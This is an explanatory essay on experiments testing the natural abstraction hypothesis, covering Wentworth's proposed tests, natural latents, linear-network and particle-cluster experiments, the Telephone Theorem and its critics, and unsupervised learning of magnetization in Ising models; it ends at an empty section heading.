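# Testing whether learners recover the known abstractions of simulated worlds

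## The hypothesis and the test that was proposed

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why different minds arrive at similar concepts. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have short summaries that contain whatever information matters far away from the system. People's everyday concepts, such as "tree" or "temperature", would be those summaries, and many other kinds of learner, including artificial neural networks, would come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), turned the idea into a research plan in his April 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

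One of his examples is a gear, which consists of a huge number of moving atoms. To predict the rest of the gearbox, you only need the angle through which the gear has turned, because noise in the parts in between wipes out the other information about the atoms. What remains is called information at a distance, and the hypothesis is that there is usually very little of it.

Wentworth's motive was practical. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about arrangements of atoms, so anyone who wants a machine to act on human wishes has to connect its internal concepts to human ones. If the hypothesis is true, both sets of concepts come from the same structure in the world, which provides a basis for translating between them. Otherwise, a network might predict the world very well using concepts that no human shares.

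### Three claims, with an experiment for each

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, all the information relevant far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He proposed testing this by running a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and checking whether the information at a distance is low-dimensional. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in daily thought and language. The experiment is nearly the same, except that the experimenter asks whether a person would recognise the summaries.

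*Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn and use approximately the same summaries. The proposed test was to train a predictor or an agent on a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look inside the trained system for a learned abstract model. This is the only one of the three experiments that involves training. Finding the right variable in a single network is weak evidence because the claim covers many architectures, so testing it requires repeating the experiment with learners that differ from one another.

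One of these claims can be true without the other. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts that learners often converge but treats this as a fact about learning under shared pressures, which need not show that the abstraction is "out there" in the world. Its main illustration is an image classifier that agrees with people about apples in ordinary photographs but confidently labels an apple a toaster after a barely visible change chosen to fool it. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had already drawn a different distinction, between the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions and the claim that a particular piece of mathematics, to do with redundant information, describes those abstractions well. Results from a learner in a simulated world could support either of these two claims without affecting the other.

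Wentworth planned a repeated cycle of experiment and theory. He would first find practical algorithms for computing the abstractions of a simulated system directly, since the brute-force calculation is intractable. He would then train various learners on such systems, see which abstractions each one learned, build a theory to match, and test the theory on new cases. He ran his own first simulations, of random linear networks, the same month. The eventual goal was what he described as a thermometer for abstractions, a standard tool that someone could use in any of a broad class of environments to obtain the abstractions there in a legible form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to apply this tool to the real world and see whether it returned concepts that humans recognise.

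One reader, reviewing the post later, complained that it gave little idea of what would count as success or failure. That seems fair, since "look for a learned abstract model" doesn't specify where to look or how good a match has to be. The programme had not settled the matter by the end of 2025. In *The Plan 2025 Update*, Wentworth distinguished a "territory-first" route, which starts from properties of physical systems, from a "mind-first" route, which involves training networks of several designs on several datasets and looking for convergence in what they represent. He considered the mind-first route much less well understood.

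### Microstates, summaries and ways of looking inside

The *microstate* of a simulated world is its complete low-level description. For a gas of 1,000 particles in three dimensions, this is 6,000 numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. A *macrovariable* is a high-level quantity computed from the microstate, such as the total energy, which is one number. A *coarse-graining* is a map from the microstate to a smaller set of macrovariables. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, break such a map into two steps. The first assigns each low-level variable either to one high-level variable or to a bin for leftovers, and the second gives a rule for computing each high-level value from the low-level values assigned to it. Many microstates usually map to the same high-level value, as intended.

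Nearly all coarse-grainings are useless. The summed velocity of every seventh particle is a perfectly good function of the gas, and nobody has a use for it. One way to tell the useful ones apart uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip starts with 1 bit of uncertainty; a reliable record of the flip removes all of it, so flip and record share 1 bit, while two unrelated flips share none. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, ask that a good summary *z* of a microstate *x* should nearly suffice to predict its own future:

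I(z at t+1 ; z at t and x at t) ≈ I(z at t+1 ; z at t)

Anyone who knows the current summary learns almost nothing more about the next one by also reading the full microstate. The energy of an isolated gas easily meets this condition because it stays constant.

A *probe* is a small model that an experimenter trains to read a given variable off a network's internal activity. *CausalWAM* (2026), for example, uses data from a synthetic process with 20 hidden variables, four of which are relevant to an agent's actions. Its probe is a regularised linear regression that predicts the true hidden variables from the learner's internal ones, fitted on some episodes and scored on others. A high score means that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but doesn't establish that the network uses it. To test that, the experimenter needs an *intervention*, a deliberate change to a variable,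 made to see what else changes. The experimenter can intervene in the simulated world, for example by doubling a particle's speed, or inside the learner, for example by overwriting the activity that seems to encode the speed.

### Two conditions, and a coin to try them on

Wentworth later defined "a good summary" more strictly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers a system with several parts and a candidate summary variable. *Mediation* holds if the parts are independent of one another given the summary. *Redundancy* holds if an observer can work out the summary from any single part. A variable that meets both conditions, at least approximately, is a *natural latent*.

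Suppose a program picks one of two coins at random. One lands heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. The program flips the chosen coin 200 times and outputs only the flips. The first 100 flips are one part of the system, the last 100 are the other, and the candidate summary is the coin's bias.

Redundancy asks how well each half gives the bias away. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 7/3, and every tail divides them by 7/3, so a half with *h* heads yields odds of

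(7/3)^(2h − 100) to 1.

At a typical 70 heads, the odds are about 500 trillion to 1. The best strategy is to guess the 70% coin if heads are in the majority and the 30% coin if tails are, tossing a fair coin to break a 50–50 tie. The guess is wrong only if a coin lands mostly on its rarer side or the tie-break picks the wrong coin, which has a binomial probability of about 0.000016, or one in 64,000. Seeing one half reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to about 0.00006 bits on average. Guesses from the two halves will disagree in roughly one run out of 32,000.

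For mediation, start with an observer who does not know the bias. The halves are then strongly dependent: the observer expects 50 heads in the second half, but after seeing 70 in the first will expect very nearly 70. Now tell the observer that the bias is 0.7. The probability of any particular sequence with *h₁* heads in the first half and *h₂* in the second is

0.7^(h₁+h₂) × 0.3^(200−h₁−h₂) = [0.7^h₁ × 0.3^(100−h₁)] × [0.7^h₂ × 0.3^(100−h₂)],

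a product of one factor for each half. The observer expects 70 heads in the second half whether the first had 60 or 80. The mutual information between the halves falls from just under 1 bit to exactly zero, so the bias is a natural latent over the two halves, exactly as regards mediation and very nearly as regards redundancy.

This no longer works if each flip in the same data is treated as a separate part. Mediation still holds, but one flip identifies the coin only 70% of the time and carries about 0.12 bits about it. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives a stronger example, three flips of a coin of unknown bias, for which no variable meets both conditions. One flip can reveal no more than its own outcome, which the other two flips do not determine. Calling a variable a natural latent therefore always involves a claim about which parts it is a latent over. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth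 and Lorell likewise group the data, splitting 1,000 rolls into two blocks of 500.

A weaker form of redundancy lets the observer use all the parts but one. A small test system in *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* shows how much weaker it is. A program draws a hidden number from a bell curve and outputs 24 noisy readings of it. A single reading gives 2.14 bits less information about the number than all 24 together, while leaving out one reading loses only 0.03 bits. The hidden number is therefore a good summary under the weak form of redundancy but not under the strong form.

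Physical systems come closer to the strong standard when the parts are large. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the detailed motions in well-separated chunks are close to independent given that temperature. The gear in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is another example. Its parts are patches of metal, an observer can estimate the rotation speed from any of them, and the rattling of distant patches is independent given that speed. The two conditions are connected to information at a distance because the information that reaches far-off parts of a system is what an observer could have recovered at each stage along the way.

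### What makes an abstraction "known"

The convergence experiment calls for an environment with known abstractions, and there are at least three ways of coming to know one.

The builder of a simulated world may have written the abstraction into the program. The coin's bias is a *planted variable* because a line of the program sets it and the flips depend on it. The 20 hidden variables behind *CausalWAM*'s data are also planted. Planting a variable guarantees that a correct answer exists, but not that it can be recovered from the data. For example, a single flip isn't enough to determine the coin's bias.

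A *derived variable* is not written into the program, but theory shows that it follows from the low-level rules. The Ising model, a standard toy model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. The rule involves only neighbours, but when the tendency to align is strong enough, most of the grid settles into one direction. That shared direction is a natural latent over chunks that lie far apart. When the tendency is weak, distant chunks are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to summarise. The correct answer therefore depends on how strong the tendency is set to be, and physicists can calculate the strength at which it changes.

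People noticed other abstractions while watching the simulation run, before any theory described them and without a line of code that defines them. These could be called *noticed variables*. The best-known example is the glider in John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. A glider is a five-cell pattern that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Gliders aren't part of Conway's rule, but anyone who watches for a while starts to track them as objects. The answer key here is a human judgement about what is worth tracking, so noticed variables are more closely tied to the claim of human-compatibility than the other kinds are.

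### Why use a simulation at all

The most obvious advantage of a simulation with a known macrovariable is that the experimenter can compare what the learner found with that variable. With photographs or text, nobody has a complete list of the variables behind the data, so an unfamiliar structure inside a network might be an error, a human concept in an unfamiliar form, or a good concept that people lack.

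Testing a method on a system with a known explanation can also reveal the method's flaws. Méloux and colleagues recall a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording could observe every signal in the chip, but the methods failed to recover its meaningful high-level organisation. The failure was visible because engineers already knew how the chip works. The same analysis of a brain might have been mistaken for a discovery. Méloux and colleagues build on this by collecting ten simulated systems with agreed high-level explanations, then deliberately breaking the explanations to see which measures of quality detect the damage.

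Simulated worlds also give experimenters a degree of access that the natural sciences seldom allow. They can read every variable at every step, set any of them to any value, and run the world again from the same starting point with one thing changed. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) relies on this access in a world of two discs moving in a bounded arena. A network receives noisy readings of the discs' positions and velocities. The experimenters then edit the network's internal state to change one component of one disc's velocity, and let the network predict onward without further observations. Since the simulator is deterministic, they can make the same change in the simulator and compute exactly where the discs should have gone.

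## Random linear networks and particle clusters: the first experiments

Wentworth's first experiment tested abstractability, the claim that whatever matters far away fits in a short summary. He described it in *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), two or three weeks after running it. He wanted to find out how short the summary would be. The simulated world was simple enough that he could compute the summary from the world's rules with ordinary matrix algebra, without training a model.

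He needed a simple world because the general calculation is intractable. To find exactly what one part of a system reveals about another, a program has to sum over every possible outcome of the unobserved noise between them, and the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is #P-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-hard.

### A world of 50,000 variables

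The world is a network of 50,000 nodes in a plane. Wentworth connected them by a Delaunay triangulation, a standard way of joining scattered points into triangles so that links run only between close neighbours. Each link is an arrow from a parent to a child, and the value of a node is a weighted sum of its parents' values plus some noise of its own:

X = w₁ × (first parent) + w₂ × (second parent) + … + noise

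Wentworth drew the weights at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. The noise is also normally distributed and is independent from node to node. This kind of model is called a linear-Gaussian network. He suggested picturing a solid object in a heat bath, whose chunks pull elastically on their neighbours while thermal noise jostles them.

He then picked three neighbourhoods at random. The first two contained 109 and 129 nodes. Suppose you want to predict the values in the second neighbourhood from those in the first. How many numbers do you need to keep from the 109 values to predict as well as you could with all of them?

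Covariance, which measures how far two variables move together, gives the answer. The covariances between the two neighbourhoods form a table *C* with 109 rows and 129 columns. A *singular value decomposition* rewrites any such table as a sum of simple pieces:

C = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each *u* is a list of 109 weights that combines the first neighbourhood into a single number, and each *v* does the same for the second with 129 weights. The *singular value* *s* is the covariance between those two numbers, and the pieces are ordered from largest *s* to smallest. If the first neighbourhood affected the second only through one quantity, such as its average, only one singular value would be non-zero. In a linear-Gaussian world, covariances capture all the dependence, so the number of non-zero singular values equals the number of variables in the summary.

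The largest eight singular values for two pairs of neighbourhoods were as follows.

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Relative to largest | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Relative to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599,000 | 1 | 750 billion | 1 |
| 2 | 122 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 58.8 billion | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 251 million | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,240 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 | 0.00020 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
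| 6 | 0.000011 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | 0.0000053 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The relative sizes matter because a computer stores these numbers to about 16 digits, and the decomposition often loses half of those digits. Wentworth therefore did not trust values much below 10⁻⁸ of the largest. By that standard, three variables summarise everything in the first neighbourhood that is relevant to the second, and three also suffice for the third. On the most generous count, the summary needs seven variables for the second neighbourhood and eight for the third.

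These counts include only strong components, and a value too small to distinguish from rounding error may not be zero. Covariance depends on how widely two quantities vary as well as how closely they are related, so a weak component could carry information about something that hardly varies. Still, the values drop by nine orders of magnitude within four components, which is hard to dismiss.

### The same summary from two vantage points

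A short summary is of more interest if different distant observers can use the same one. To test whether they can, Wentworth compared the first neighbourhood's weights from two decompositions, one computed against neighbourhood 2 and the other against neighbourhood 3. The top two lists of weights had correlations of about 0.996 between the decompositions, whereas two unrelated lists of 109 random weights would typically have a correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative. The next few lists also correlated strongly, but after that the correlations were just noise. So observers in two different places need nearly the same two leading variables from the first neighbourhood, as the hypothesis predicts.

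Wentworth published detailed numbers for one run. Slides from an undated talk he gave show the same singular values, so they don't add a second run. He described other runs as similar, with summaries of two, four or five variables and sometimes more or less agreement between vantage points. The method mainly failed when two neighbourhoods happened to overlap or lie very close together.

Wentworth had to rule out the possibility that his summary was just the edge of the neighbourhood. Influence can only leave a neighbourhood through the nodes on its edge, which form a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside independent of the outside. The edge is therefore always a valid summary, and it is the same for every distant observer. To test this explanation, Wentworth fixed the centre of a neighbourhood and enlarged its radius step by step. The number of edge nodes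 grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat. Evidently, most of the influence that crosses the edge dies out before it gets far.

One reader asked whether the second neighbourhood was needed. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of variables that vary most within a single dataset, and it might pick out the same summary from the first neighbourhood alone. Wentworth thought it would if the neighbourhood were large enough to contain several chunks far apart, since only information that travels far would show up in all of them. This is an early version of the redundancy condition. In a small neighbourhood, the analysis would also pick up internal variation that never spreads beyond it.

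### Choosing the graph and the weights

Two of Wentworth's choices could have produced the result by themselves, and he discussed both. One was to use a planar graph. Mathematicians more often study Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being linked. Almost no nodes in such graphs are far apart. With six links per node, roughly the average in a planar triangulation, most pairs among 50,000 nodes would be about six steps apart, whereas crossing the triangulation takes on the order of 200 steps.

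Wentworth repeated the experiment on Erdős–Rényi graphs and got summaries of 10 or 12 variables rather than two to four. The summary variables agreed between some vantage points but not others. He considered this surprisingly good for neighbourhoods only a few steps apart, and argued that physical systems rarely look like such graphs because even social networks and the chemical networks in cells have local clusters. When a reader asked about two- or three-dimensional worlds, he reported no separate test but expected them to do at least as well as the Erdős–Rényi graphs. The comparison between the planar and Erdős–Rényi graphs suggests that the short summaries depend heavily on locality, which the planar graph has by construction.

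The other choice was the size of the weights. Consider a single chain in which each node equals *w* times the previous one plus noise. With *w* = 0.9, the first node's contribution after 100 steps has shrunk to 0.00003 of its original size and is lost in the noise. With *w* = 1.1, it has grown nearly 14,000-fold, and every late node is in effect a multiple of what happened near the start. Similarly, if the network's weights are small, nothing survives over a distance and the summary is empty, while if they are large, one giant component dominates the system and the summary is a single number.

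Both regimes abstract well, but trivially. Wentworth set the variance at 2/3 to put the network at the boundary between them, where more complicated behaviour was most likely to appear. He reasoned that if the summaries were short even there, they should be short everywhere. That is plausible, although he gave no singular values for other settings.

Another reader objected that the network resembled inanimate matter. Living things and machines adjust many parts to hold some quantity steady, and random weights would almost never produce such coordination. Wentworth answered that a system that regulates some quantity will make information about it available wherever it is needed, so the quantity should be easier to find at a distance. He said he had not worked out the mathematics.

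The experiment supports abstractability for one kind of world. It provides no evidence about human-compatibility, because people have no word for a weighted sum of 109 random nodes. It also provides no evidence about convergence, because it included no learner whose internal variables could be compared with the summary.

### Why the linear method stopped at linear systems

Wentworth had given himself six months to work mainly on this project. He expected to move on to more realistic systems quickly, because almost any smooth system looks linear at a small enough scale. A program could approximate the system by a linear one in each small region, measure how fast nearby trajectories separate there, and use that to work out which information would survive. In the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he reported that chaos had made the plan fail.

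In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they dominate the system's later behaviour. Uncertainty about the wing-flaps of butterflies, for example, soon becomes uncertainty about the path of a hurricane. Wentworth regards this as central to abstraction, since the useful summary of a system is the information that chaos doesn't wipe out. A method for finding summaries therefore has to detect chaos, which a linear approximation cannot do.

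A small example shows why. One rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops anything before the decimal point, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. This rule is chaotic, while plain doubling, which drops nothing, is not. Almost everywhere, both rules stretch a small enough gap to twice its width, so they look identical locally. If someone reads off the number after ten steps of plain doubling to an accuracy of 0.001, the reading fixes the starting number to within about a millionth. Under the chaotic rule, the same reading leaves 1,024 candidates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the information about the starting number is lost even though the local stretching is the same.

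The difference comes from the folding back, which you can't see in a small region. Wentworth pointed out that a chaotic system eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, by a long loop that runs outside any small box around that point. Inside the box, you can still measure how fast trajectories diverge, but not what information is lost by the time the trajectory returns.

### The Telephone Theorem

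With the fast method ruled out, Wentworth returned to theory. Besides the amount of computation required, storage was a problem. A full description of the information one chunk of a chair gives about another would list a probability for every combination of states of the small patches of wood in it. Twenty patches with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations. He needed a more compact way to represent this information, and *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) was his main attempt to find one.

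The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M₀ and the later versions M₁, M₂ and so on, each depending only on the one before. The argument has three steps:

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never increase with *n*, because no player can add information about the original that the previous player did not pass on.
2. It can't fall below zero either, so it must level off at some limit.
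3. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Whatever information remains passes from player to player almost perfectly.

In the long run, then, any given piece of information is either conserved or lost. The theorem also describes what perfect conservation requires. Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain the same information about M₀ only if there are functions *f* and *g* such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

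and these functions carry all the information that Mₙ has about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equation a *deterministic constraint*. If every player garbles the words but keeps the number of syllables, the number of syllables is the constraint, and it is all that anyone at the end of the line can learn about the original.

For the proof, let *f*(Mₙ) be the list of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to every possible original message after hearing Mₙ, and define *g*(Mₙ₊₁) in the same way. If no information is lost between the two players, hearing either version must lead to the same list, so *f*(Mₙ) = *g*(Mₙ₊₁), which is the constraint.

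In a physical system, the players are successive layers between a source and an observer. If you measure a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the layers are shells of air, each of which screens off everything inside it. The layers can also be successive moments in time, as in a closed box of gas, where chaos erases the details of the molecules and leaves conserved quantities such as energy.

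The theorem was meant to make the summaries of realistic simulations computable. Finding a constraint requires solving equations, which can be difficult but avoids summing over every possible course of the noise. The answer is also compact, because a program can store the functions *f* and *g* instead of an enormous table of probabilities. Wentworth hoped this would lead to the thermometer for abstractions he had planned.

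The constraint need not hold exactly at any finite stage. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, and throws the original away. They then cut two new strings to match each of those, and so on. No string ever exactly matches its predecessor, and after 100 generations a single string is typically about 10 mm off. But the number of strings doubles each time, so each generation adds less error to the average length than the one before, and the total error of the average never exceeds that of one 1 mm measurement. The constraint is on this average, and it becomes exact only in the limit. Wentworth suspected that all such limiting constraints are averages of this kind but hadn't proved it.

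### What the theorem leaves open

One reader of the post called the mathematics close to tautological. By definition, the probabilities that Mₙ implies for M₀ are all one needs to remember to predict M₀ from Mₙ, and a quantity that never rises and has a floor must converge. People want a recipe for finding something like temperature or pressure in an unfamiliar system, and the theorem doesn't supply one. The reader also noted that the theorem concerns many distant observers of one fixed source, and doesn't show that a nearby observer can discard details and still predict many different distant things.

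Chan, Lang and Jenner, who wrote out the first complete formal proof, raised a more practical difficulty. The theorem only covers the limit of infinite distance, whereas useful abstractions apply at moderate distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, but it is noise in another galaxy, and no information about the gear remains by the end of the universe. They also pointed out that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, so they disagreed with Wentworth's claim that the existence of low-dimensional summaries was now "basically proven". Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited, and later that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

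Critics also objected that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. If two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero, each position reveals which side the other particle is on, so the system contains redundant information. Describing the same system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them removes the redundancy. Wentworth replied that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours describing the world patch by patch. His critics remained doubtful because physicists routinely use midpoints and separations. In the linear network, the question hardly arises because the graph already specifies what counts as a patch.

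A second line of theory, based on the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, fared worse. The theorem implies, roughly, that if many variables are independent given a short summary, their probabilities must take a compact mathematical form called an exponential family, which includes the bell curve. Wentworth spent months generalising the theorem, hoping that natural abstractions would always lead to that form. He reported a satisfying proof in the December 2022 update to *The Plan*, his account of his wider research programme. By March 2023 he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong and that he thought there was an 80% chance the whole statement was false.

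### Two clusters of particles

*A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (2023) applied singular values to a more physical system. It has 500 particles at random positions in a cube with sides of length 1, and another 450 in an identical cube shifted by two units along each axis. The quantity of interest is the gravitational potential that the first cluster produces at the position of each particle in the second:

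φ(yⱼ) = −Σᵢ 1 / |yⱼ − xᵢ|

The positions in the first cluster amount to 1,500 numbers. If the clusters were very far apart, the three coordinates of its centre of mass would be enough, because a distant cluster pulls like a single point. If the clusters overlapped, particles would pass close to one another and there might be no short summary. The test covered distances between these two extremes.

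The method computes the *Jacobian*, a table of how much each of the 450 potentials changes when each of the 1,500 coordinates changes slightly. If the potentials depend on the positions only through *k* summary numbers, then by the chain rule the Jacobian has at most *k* non-zero singular values, out of a possible 450. In the run shown, the singular values fell to the level of numerical error after about the first 120.

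The singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a precision of roughly 10 to 15%, adding a few more made little difference, and then a further batch reduced the error again. A natural explanation is the series physicists use to describe a distant cluster's pull, which starts with a point mass, then adds a correction for lopsidedness and finer corrections for shape. The corrections come in groups, and each group fades faster with distance than the one before. The fast multipole method, a standard algorithm for simulating many particles, already uses such a series to summarize clusters.

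The staircase helps answer the objection about infinite limits because it shows what a summary can look like at a moderate distance. The size of the summary depends on the accuracy required. A few numbers are enough for a rough prediction and about 120 for a nearly exact one, with natural stopping points in between.

But the particles don't move, and the Jacobian describes small changes around one random arrangement, so this is again a local linear approximation. The post acknowledged that the method would fail for discrete systems, which have no derivatives, and for chaotic ones, whose derivatives typically blow up. It also noted that chaos is probably responsible for much of the useful abstraction in the real world. As in the linear network, the summary came directly from the equations, without a learner.

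### The experiment that did not follow

The original plan also included a convergence experiment with a trained learner. Wentworth listed it again in September 2021, explaining that the algorithms for computing abstractions had to come first. In December 2022 he wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by the middle of that year, and that this "basically didn't happen". Neither progress report gives a result from a convergence experiment.

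The December 2022 report mentions two other computations that he had not written up. He and the researcher Jeffery Andrade had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, but this basically did not work. He had also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a network that generates images, and that worked quite well. He later explained that this was a small network for handwritten digits, and that he had counted finding any natural way at all to move parts of the picture as success. This experiment finally used a trained network, but there was no list of true variables to check the results against. In late 2023, he and Lorell began a more ambitious project that also used a trained network and lacked such a list, an image editor that would let users adjust natural latents inside an image generator. After three to four months the editor did not work very well, and they came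 to regard the project as a mistake.

Chan, Lang and Jenner had complained about the lack of experiments in March 2023. They noted that Wentworth himself considered the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim and had sounded optimistic three times in 2021 about running tests soon. Almost two years after the announcement, no major test had appeared. They thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on convergence without the theory, and that the results so far were mixed. Image networks trained separately often develop similar internal features, but a 2023 study by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found that networks of the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, could learn different representations of a simple algebraic task.

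Wentworth replied that he ran experiments only to help him find the right answers, not to assemble an impressive, defensible proof. He said he already had plenty of informal evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis. He was still working out the details, where it is hardest to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing.

That is a reasonable way to choose one's own next step, but it gives other people little to go on. The linear network clearly succeeded on a question about the world, but the convergence claim, which is about learners, had not advanced since April 2021. In a later retrospective, one of the three critics stood by the criticisms and regretted not saying more bluntly that Wentworth's writing was much more optimistic than their own view. The critic added that people by then discussed natural abstractions much less, perhaps because other research directions had drawn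 attention away. Another reviewer argued that if all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, someone has to study learning itself, including how much data and computation it takes to learn a given abstraction, and that more physics would not fill this gap.

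## Spin models: finding magnetization and phases without labels

Physicists were applying learning algorithms to simulated magnets by 2016, five years before Wentworth proposed his test. They hoped to find undescribed phases of matter, and they checked their methods on models whose phases were already known. These checks were similar to the convergence experiment because the learner saw only microstates, and the physicists compared its result with a macrovariable known from theory.

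### The Ising model and its order parameter

Most of this work uses the two-dimensional Ising model. Each site of a square grid holds a spin *s*, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of a configuration is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring sites. With J = 1, each aligned pair lowers the energy by 1 and each misaligned pair raises it by 1. At temperature T, the probability of a configuration is proportional to exp(−E/T), so low energies are favoured, but less strongly when T is high.

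Suppose every spin points up. Flipping one leaves it pointing opposite to its four neighbours and raises the energy by 8, which makes the new configuration exp(−8/T) times as probable as the original. That factor is about 0.0003 at T = 1 and 0.2 at T = 5. The spins therefore stay almost entirely aligned at low temperatures and are nearly independent at high ones. Lars Onsager solved the model exactly in 1944. On an infinite grid, the change happens at a sharp critical temperature, T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

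An *order parameter* is a quantity that is zero in the disordered phase and non-zero in the ordered one. Here it is the magnetization, the mean of all N spins:

M = (1/N) Σ sᵢ.

Flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so a cold grid is as likely to settle mostly down as mostly up. For this reason, physicists often use the absolute value of the magnetization M. M does not appear in the energy function, so it is a derived variable.

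### What the first learners received and returned

Wang (2016), in *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning*, applied principal component analysis to 100 configurations at each of 14 temperatures from 1.6 to 2.9, on grids of up to 80 × 80 spins. Wang withheld the temperatures, the energy function and information about which spins were neighbours. The single dominant component weighted every spin nearly equally, which makes it the magnetization up to a constant factor. The samples from larger grids split into three clusters when plotted along the top two components, one for hot grids and one each for cold grids pointing up and down.

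Wang's second, harder test used an Ising model with exactly half of the spins up at all times, so that M is always zero. When cold, the up spins and the down spins separate into two bands. The analysis returned four leading components, whose weights rise and fall once across the grid, horizontally or vertically. The sum of their squares separates cold samples from hot ones. This was closer to a discovery because Wang had not known beforehand which quantity would mark the transition, although it was Wang who thought of summing the squares, after looking at plots.

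Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, trained a variational autoencoder on 50,000 Ising samples of 28 × 28 spins. An *autoencoder* is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers, called latent variables, and is trained to rebuild the input from them. A *variational* autoencoder also keeps the distribution of those numbers close to a bell curve. Wetzel's had a single latent variable, and plotting it against the magnetization of each sample gave nearly a straight line. When Wetzel allowed a second latent variable, it stayed close to zero.

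The method also worked on the antiferromagnet, where J = −1 and neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions. At low temperature the spins form a checkerboard, so their mean is zero. The latent variable instead followed the *staggered* magnetization, which is the mean after reversing every second spin. Later researchers got similar results for other systems, including a three-dimensional Ising model, a spin glass (a magnet with conflicting couplings) and several alloys, all listed in the review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025).

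Wetzel compared two kinds of principal component analysis, a plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder on the ordinary Ising model. All four methods found a variable clearly correlated with magnetization. The principal component methods were slightly more accurate than the variational autoencoder, and the plain autoencoder was the least accurate. This is some evidence of convergence, but the four methods compress the same samples by closely related criteria. Wetzel also chose the number of latent variables to suit each model.

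### Why the first component is the mean spin

A short calculation shows how little the learner needs in order to succeed. Principal component analysis picks weights wᵢ, with squares that sum to 1, to maximise the variance of Σ wᵢsᵢ. Each spin is up as often as down, so its average is zero and the variance is

Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼCᵢⱼ, where Cᵢⱼ is the average of sᵢsⱼ.

Two facts about C are enough. It has no negative entries, because a preference for alignment never makes two spins tend to disagree. And if the grid wraps around at its edges, every site has the same surroundings, so every row of C adds up to the same total, λ. Since wᵢwⱼ is never more than (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2,

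variance ≤ Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ(wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = λ Σ wᵢ² = λ.

Equal weights of 1/√N reach this maximum, so the first component is √N times the mean spin. It is one of thousands of components, but its share of the total variance is the average of M², about 42% for a very large grid at Wang's 14 temperatures.

This argument is not specific to magnets. Wang remarked that the learner had in effect found the grid's brightness, if you treat the grid as a picture. *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Hu, Singh and Scalettar, 2017) repeated the analysis with 400,000 samples and called the result "not surprising", since the order parameter is so evident. The experimenters also helped the learner by mixing samples from temperatures on both sides of T_c. With hot samples alone, the average of M² would be close to zero and no component would stand out.

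So the success owes little to the learner. This is consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that even crude learners will find good summaries. They wouldn't find every well-defined function of the grid, such as the parity of the number of up spins. But the hypothesis is about information that matters far away, whereas principal component analysis finds whatever varies most. In the Ising model the two coincide, so success there can't distinguish between them.

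### Squared spins, vortices and gauge models

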